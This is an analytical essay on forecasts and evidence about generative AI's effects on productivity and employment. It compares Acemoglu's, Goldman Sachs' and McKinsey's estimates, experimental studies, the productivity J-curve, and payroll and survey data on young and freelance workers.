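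Jones and Tonetti, who study the history of automation, suggest that forecasts can miss productivity gains even from existing tasks. In their model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker. Acemoglu ignores improvements in tasks that machines already perform because he argues that generative AI affects different tasks from older software. But if AI takes over a task in 2025 and gets much better at it by 2030, his fixed saving of 27% misses most of the gain. The missed gain is limited because a task that gets very cheap also becomes a smaller part of total costs, so further improvements to it count for less.

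The inputs are also old. The exposure ratings date from 2023, and the experiments behind the 27% used models of the GPT-3.5 generation or earlier. Better models should raise both average exposure and the 27%, but new ratings won't establish by how much, because ratings from newer models differ almost fourfold on average exposure and the TFP estimate changes in proportion. Defending his figures in Fortune (2024), Acemoglu wrote that doctors could benefit from AI in diagnosis and prescribing, but would need far more reliable models than the chatbots of the time.

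### Goldman Sachs's 7%

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* in March 2023. They built their own exposure measure from O*NET, judging that AI could do 13 of its 39 broad work activities, up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale. For example, calculating the interest cost of financing a new building is level 4, and analysing the cost of medical care at every American hospital is level 6. They excluded jobs that people do mainly outdoors or with their hands. On this basis, they estimated that AI could automate a quarter of American work.

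They then split workers into three groups. AI would replace the 7% whose jobs are at least half exposed and assist the 63% whose jobs are 10% to 49% exposed, and the remaining 30% would see little change. Most of the replaced workers would find new jobs in which they were only slightly less productive. The assisted workers would become more productive at the rate earlier studies found in firms adopting AI, typically 2 to 3 percentage points a year. Together these effects would add about 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years.

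Most of the boost comes from the assisted workers, since Hatzius and colleagues still estimate 1.2 points a year if nobody loses a job. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the firm studies, which are weak evidence. They cover older kinds of AI, as Hatzius and colleagues acknowledge, and firms that adopt new technology early may well have been growing faster anyway.

The ten years also begin whenever about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, rather than on a fixed date. Electric motors and personal computers took around 20 years after their invention to reach that level. Spreading the same gains over 30 years would cut the annual boost to a third of its size, and changing the assumed difficulty of the tasks AI can handle puts the boost anywhere from 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

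They adjusted for each country's mix of industries to get a global figure of 1.4 points a year, which they translated into a 7% rise in global GDP. This is puzzling, because 1.4 points a year for ten years compounds to about 15%. They expected a later effect in emerging economies, which may explain some of the difference. They also considered the exercise too uncertain to include in the bank's own economic forecasts, a caveat that later accounts of the 7% figure rarely included.

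Goldman's scenario raises US output per worker by about 15%. Acemoglu's GDP gain of about 1.2% is comparable because he holds the size of the workforce constant. Exposure explains little of the gap, since Goldman starts from 25% of work and Acemoglu from 20%. The gap comes mainly from their assumptions about adoption and the size of the gains. Acemoglu assumes that more than three-quarters of the exposed work will still be done without AI after ten years. Goldman starts counting only once AI is already widespread, and then applies large gains to most of the workforce.

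McKinsey's 2023 estimate is harder to compare with either. The consultancy valued generative AI at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year in corporate profits, based on 63 uses (The National, 2023). That total adds up business opportunities, and competition could force companies to pass much of it on to customers as lower prices. McKinsey also projected an extra 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points of annual GDP growth in advanced economies, but Acemoglu notes that this includes the effects of other automation technologies as well as AI.

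### What Goldman expects now

In 2024 Jim Covello, Goldman's head of stock research, publicly disagreed with the bank's economists. He argued that AI was too expensive for the simple work it could do and couldn't yet handle the complex problems that would justify the spending. His doubts were about profitability, the same step of the calculation as Acemoglu's 23%.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Briggs and Dong still estimated that AI could automate 25% of work hours and would eventually raise labour productivity by 15%, displacing 6% to 7% of jobs in the process. The later figure of 15 million displaced workers rests on a historical rule of thumb, described in the Miami Herald, that each 1% productivity gain from technology has tended to raise the rate of job destruction by about half a percentage point over the next two years.

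In March 2026, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and economy-wide productivity, though it did find gains of around 30% in two areas of use, according to Fortune (2026). *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hatzius expected the AI boom's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, but still believed that the investment would eventually raise productivity.

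Strong AI investment doesn't confirm a productivity forecast, because building a data centre adds to GDP during construction even if nobody ever uses it. The investment also adds less to growth than headlines suggest. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) estimates its net contribution to measured American growth at about 0.1 percentage points.

### Experiments as a check on the savings

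Acemoglu's 27% is the average of results from two studies. Noy and Zhang gave office workers short writing tasks, such as press releases, and those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster and did better work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed customer-service staff as their company introduced an AI assistant, and found a productivity gain of 14% on average but none for the best fifth of staff. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with an AI tool finished a standard coding task 55.8% faster. Acemoglu left this result out of his main estimate because the task was so narrow. Including it raises his estimate of the ten-year TFP gain to 0.89%.

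The 14% gain may understate the longer-run effect. Aghion and Bunel point out that it describes the first month, and that the gain settled at about 25% after three months as staff got used to the tool. That is close to the 27% average Acemoglu uses, so his average may be about right even if the 14% that went into it is too low.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got a very different result in 2025. It had 16 experienced developers work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. In early 2026 METR reported a follow-up that pointed towards a speed-up, but considered the estimate of its size unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where it would help most. The first result is therefore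 little guide to the effect of current tools. It is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, which is a problem for any forecast that relies on their estimates.

Even a reliable gain on one task may not show up in a firm's results. The firm benefits only if the worker does something useful with the time saved. If a programmer writes code twice as fast but the colleague who checks it works no faster, the firm releases no more software than before. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, finds that revenue per worker is rising at the seven biggest technology companies but flat across the rest of the S&P 500.

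Factories had the same problem with electricity. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electrified factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along a central shaft. Productivity rose only after small electric motors let owners arrange machines to suit the work. A half-hour experiment with a tool can't measure the effect of a firm reorganising around it, so experiments can understate the eventual gain as well as overstate the immediate one.

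### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson linked this delay to how official statistics measure productivity. If a firm has ten of its 100 staff spend a year redesigning its work around AI, the statistics count all 100 as labour but don't count the redesign as output, so measured productivity falls by about 10%. In later years the redesign raises output with no extra input for the statisticians to record, so measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity, and its path on a graph looks like a J.

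Optimists use this argument to explain why a powerful technology has had so little visible effect. Acemoglu instead uses it to suggest that his own figure is too high, because one earlier study of digital technology predicted that the flat part of the curve would last at least 20 years.

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the upswing had begun. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. One strong year is weak evidence, because productivity also jumps when firms cut staff or demand recovers, but longer-term data give his argument some support. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) reports annual productivity growth of 2% over the previous five years, against about 1.5% before the pandemic. Technology and related industries contributed 0.3 to 0.4 percentage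 points of the acceleration. The bank thought it was too early to credit all of that to AI, and some of those five years came before ChatGPT.

Slok, by contrast, sees no lift from AI in the San Francisco Fed's measure of TFP, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. A believer in the J-curve could answer that this measure still misses the unrecorded investment. The theory is hard to refute because its supporters can attribute weak productivity to investment and strong productivity to the payoff. It would be hard to defend if firms finished reorganising and productivity stayed flat, or if the acceleration came mostly from industries that hardly use AI.

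### What goes into baseline forecasts

Forecasters are much more cautious in their baseline forecasts than in their scenarios. Goldman Sachs' 2025 projection has American productivity growing by 1.7% a year through 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s, an acceleration of 0.2 points, compared with 1.5 points in its 2023 scenario. The bank had already separated its baseline from that scenario in *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, which forecast that AI would be adding 0.4 points to annual American GDP growth by 2034. That forecast uses the same estimate that 25% of work is exposed to AI, and is lower mostly because it assumes slow adoption.

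The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that analyses federal policy, also builds its estimate from tasks and assumes gradual adoption. According to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), it projects a total gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3% by 2055, with the annual boost peaking at 0.1 to 0.2 points. Apollo's table may be unreliable, because it gives Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, while the figure in their paper is 0.68. If its Penn Wharton figures are right, the 2035 gain is more than double Acemoglu's 0.66% for TFP, but close to the top of his range for GDP.

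## Whether exposed occupations have lost jobs

When workers become more productive, employment in their occupation can rise or fall, depending on how much more people buy as the product gets cheaper. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that fill half of a worker's day. Each unit of output then needs 25% less labour. If labour is the only cost and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, the price also falls by 25%. With an elasticity of *e*, sales change by a factor of 0.75^(−*e*) and employment by a factor of 0.75 × 0.75^(−*e*), or 0.75^(1−*e*).

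| Elasticity | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +15% | −13% |
| 1 | +33% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +54% | +15% |

Exposure is the same in all three rows. The assumptions also favour workers, because most firms have costs other than labour. If labour is only half of the cost, the price falls by 12.5%, and employment drops by 8% even with an elasticity of 1.5. The occupation would grow only if the elasticity were above about 2.2. Imas argues more generally in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that even full automation of a task can lead to more hiring and higher wages in an occupation, or to layoffs.

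How exposure is spread across a job's tasks also matters. According to Anthropic's summary of their work, Hampole and colleagues argue that higher average exposure reduces demand for labour, but less so when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. One plausible reason is that workers can spend the time AI saves them on their other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb consider jobs in which the tasks depend on one another, so that one badly done task spoils the result. In such a job, employment might not fall until AI can do some of every task. Two occupations with the same exposure score could therefore have quite different prospects, and stable employment in the first few years wouldn't rule out a sudden change later.

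### OpenAI's attempt to add demand

OpenAI has tried to include some of this in its own classification of jobs. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) starts from Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings and adds two judgments, both made with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models. The first is whether the work needs a human for physical, legal or personal reasons. Court reporters, for example, score very high on exposure, but most jurisdictions require a person to certify the transcript. The second is how much customers' purchases would grow over two to three years if the price fell by 10%.

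Richmond then sorts 921 occupations into four groups. The table gives each group's share of American jobs, its theoretical exposure, the share of its work time that shows up in ChatGPT use, and the change in its unemployment rate between early 2024 and early 2026.

| Group | Share of jobs | Theoretical exposure | ChatGPT use | Change in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90% | 24% | +0.3 points |
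| Will reorganise, perhaps with fewer workers | 24% | 67% | 15% | +0.3 points |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72% | 23% | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27% | 6% | +0.6 points |

Richmond treats the ChatGPT data as support for the framework because use is much higher in the high-risk group than in the least affected one. But use is almost as high in the jobs that could grow, so these data can't show whether the framework separates growing jobs from shrinking ones. Whether it does depends on the elasticities, which Richmond calls the least directly observed part of the framework. For teachers, the model's estimates range from 0.3 to 0.45 in absolute value, while a study of Wisconsin teachers found 0.72.

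An occupation's category can depend heavily on these estimates. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) lists software developers among the jobs that could grow, while OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) puts them among those that will reorganise. It is right to consider demand and the need for a human alongside exposure, but a language model's guesses about these factors are a weak basis for predicting which occupations will shrink. Richmond says the categories are not forecasts of job losses.

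### How Frey and Osborne's predictions turned out

Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities are old enough to backtest, or compare with what later happened. Coelli and Borland did this for 701 American occupations between 2013 and 2018. They tested only whether occupations with higher probabilities had grown more slowly. They didn't test whether 47% of jobs had disappeared, since Frey and Osborne hadn't tried to predict that.

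Employment grew slightly more slowly in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated more likely to be automated. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less over the five years than one with a probability of 0. But the probabilities explained only about 2% of the variation in growth, and employment in the high-risk occupations still rose by about 7.4%. The number of personal care aides, who were rated high-risk, nearly doubled to more than 2 million.

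Coelli and Borland then took account of whether each job was routine or non-routine, and manual or mental. The 6.6-point gap shrank to 2.7 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Routine mental jobs, mostly in offices and sales, had grown by about 1%, while the other three groups had grown by 11% to 12%. Frey and Osborne's scores therefore added nothing detectable to a classification that economists already had. Without this adjustment, the slow growth of high-risk jobs might have looked like a success for the new method. However, five years is a short time to test a prediction about the next decade or two.

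Georgieff and Milanez (2021) made a larger comparison for the OECD in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, covering 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones, and total employment rose in every country. Workers with little education became more concentrated in high-risk jobs, but their employment rate didn't fall relative to other groups, largely because there were fewer of them looking for work. A ranking can evidently help find slow-growing jobs even if few of those jobs disappear, but the comparison doesn't establish that automation caused the slower growth.

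*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a more recent backtest published as a working paper by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared Frey and Osborne's scores with employment in 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024. On average, employment rose by 8% in low-risk occupations, but it fell more in moderate-risk occupations (6%) than in high-risk ones (3%).

These averages give every occupation equal weight, regardless of size. The number of fashion and other models rose by 131%, and without them the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as the moderate one. The 70 occupations also aren't a representative sample, because they come from lists of the jobs with the highest and lowest scores on Microsoft's measure of AI use, which leave out most jobs in the middle. The period also includes the pandemic. The large losses among telemarketers (−51%) and switchboard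 operators (−47%) were predictable, but roofers' helpers also lost 42% of their jobs, and chatbots can't have caused much of that decline.

Broady and colleagues also found that total employment rose by 4% in the occupations at the top of Microsoft's scale of AI applicability and fell by about 1% in those at the bottom. Since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, much of this difference reflects how the pandemic hit manual and in-person work.

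Combining several scores might give better predictions. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, used state unemployment-insurance records from 2010 to 2020 and found that a combination of scores predicted an occupation's unemployment risk, though individual scores didn't. Lund and colleagues report that the combined score explained 29.8% of the variation in risk by itself, and added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region already explained. This is much better than Coelli and Borland's result, but the combination gives more weight to the scores that proved informative. A harder test would be to fix the weights in advance and predict later years, particularly because the data end before generative AI was in wide use.

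### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on generative AI comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. They found no widespread displacement. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs.

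Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people into these jobs. Firms didn't dismiss more young workers, and base pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge from experience, which would hurt beginners most.

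Several findings point towards AI as a cause. The shortfall remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It is largest in occupations where Claude users mostly hand tasks over (automation), and doesn't appear where they mostly use Claude as an assistant (augmentation). It is also larger in states with more Claude use, although those states may differ in other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect, and give three reasons for caution.

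- **Education.** Without adjustments, employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of jobs relative to the least exposed. Taking account of the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points, and adding interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. The adjustment could be removing a real effect if AI replaces what people learn at university. It could equally be removing the effect of a weak market for graduates.
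- **Earlier trends.** Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and then fell back. About 13 points of their 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 just reversed that boom. The other 17 came after exposed jobs had returned to their earlier position, so a return to normal can't explain them.
- **The sample.** ADP's clients are larger than the average firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. They disagree mainly about education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of that.

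In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) looked for the same pattern in the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly American labour-force survey. They had language models from three companies rate what AI could do at four stages, from before chatbots to AI agents, and then tested whether employment changed more in the occupations whose exposure had risen most. Between early 2023 and early 2026, total employment in those occupations didn't fall, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each 12-point rise in exposure. Twelve points is roughly the difference between the average office job and the average computer job.

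According to Lund and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper, from 2025, linked a 10-point rise in exposure to a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points across exposed occupations. The new version, which covers a longer period and uses a rebuilt exposure score, no longer finds an overall loss. This change is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single estimate from this young literature.

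The decline that Dominski and colleagues find is concentrated among young people without a degree and comes mostly from office and customer-service jobs, so a weak graduate market can't easily explain it. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations. Software and other technical jobs contributed little to the decline, despite the attention they have received.

They ran the same comparison for 2017 to 2022 and found no such pattern, so the decline isn't just a long-running trend. But this test can't rule out another change after 2022 that affected the same jobs, such as a change in remote work. Controlling for how common remote work was in each occupation, and how that changed, cuts the estimated decline by up to half.

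Two quite different sources therefore provide fairly strong evidence that fewer young Americans are entering exposed occupations. Whether AI caused most of the decline is much less certain.

### Why unemployment hasn't risen

Surveys of unemployment have mostly found nothing unusual. In August 2025, Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared five exposure measures in *AI and Jobs*, a report from the think tank Economic Innovation Group. By their main measure, unemployment had risen by 0.30 percentage points since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. Exposed workers weren't leaving the labour force or moving to less exposed occupations in greater numbers.

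Two of the five measures, both of which use ratings from language models, showed unemployment rising slightly faster among exposed workers, by 0.2 and 0.3 points. Eckhardt and Goldschlag considered these differences very small. They pointed out that exposed workers differ from others in education and pay, so even a large difference wouldn't have proved that AI was the cause. Their data are also old, from a time when only about 9% of American businesses reported using AI to produce goods or services.

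Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic reached a similar result in March 2026 using observed exposure, a measure based on Claude use. The difference in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no observed exposure had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. Their method could detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point, so it would detect a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%, but it could miss a modest effect.

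It could also miss young people who never got a first job, because the CPS assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The rate of starting work in highly exposed occupations was 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a result that is only just statistically significant. They found no fall among older workers. These results fit the payroll data, though some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to university.

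Anthropic also compared its scores with the BLS employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, while Eloundou and colleagues' scores show no such relationship. Anthropic treats this as some validation of its measure, but the evidence is weak because it compares one forecast with another. Anthropic notes that past government projections were little more informative than extending existing trends. It also cites an earlier study that identified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, most of which were still growing at a healthy rate ten years later.

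Evidence from the Nordic countries is more reassuring than the American payroll data. Dominski and colleagues list Humlum and Vestergaard's study of chatbot adoption in Denmark among the papers that find little overall effect on employment or earnings. They also cite three newer studies of Nordic administrative records that find little effect on young workers. Administrative records cover far more people than surveys, so small samples are less of a problem. But employment rules and hiring practices differ between countries, so a null result in Denmark doesn't show that American firms have behaved the same way.

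With data on which firms have adopted AI, researchers can compare adopters with non-adopters rather than relying on exposure scores alone. These comparisons don't settle whether AI caused any difference in employment, because growing firms may be more likely to adopt it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that such comparisons can miss effects on other firms. For instance, if an adopter wins customers from a competitor, the job losses may occur at the competitor.

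### Freelancers

Online freelance markets are a good place to look for early effects. A client typically buys a single piece of work, such as an article or a logo, so the worker has no other tasks to keep them employed if AI can do that one. The client can also stop hiring without dismissing anyone, by not posting the next job, while an employer has to reorganise a department or wait for people to leave.

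Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied one such market in *The short-term effects of generative artificial intelligence on employment* and found that freelancers in the occupations most affected by the new tools got less work and earned less. The comparison is fairly clean because ChatGPT's release was sudden and freelancers in affected and unaffected fields used the same platform before and after it. The result is therefore better evidence that AI caused the losses than a slow divergence between occupations over several years would be. But the study covers the short term in a market where workers have almost no protection from a fall in demand, so it can't show how large the effect is on ordinary employees. A fall in freelance work may also overstate the loss of jobs if clients have their own staff do the work with AI.
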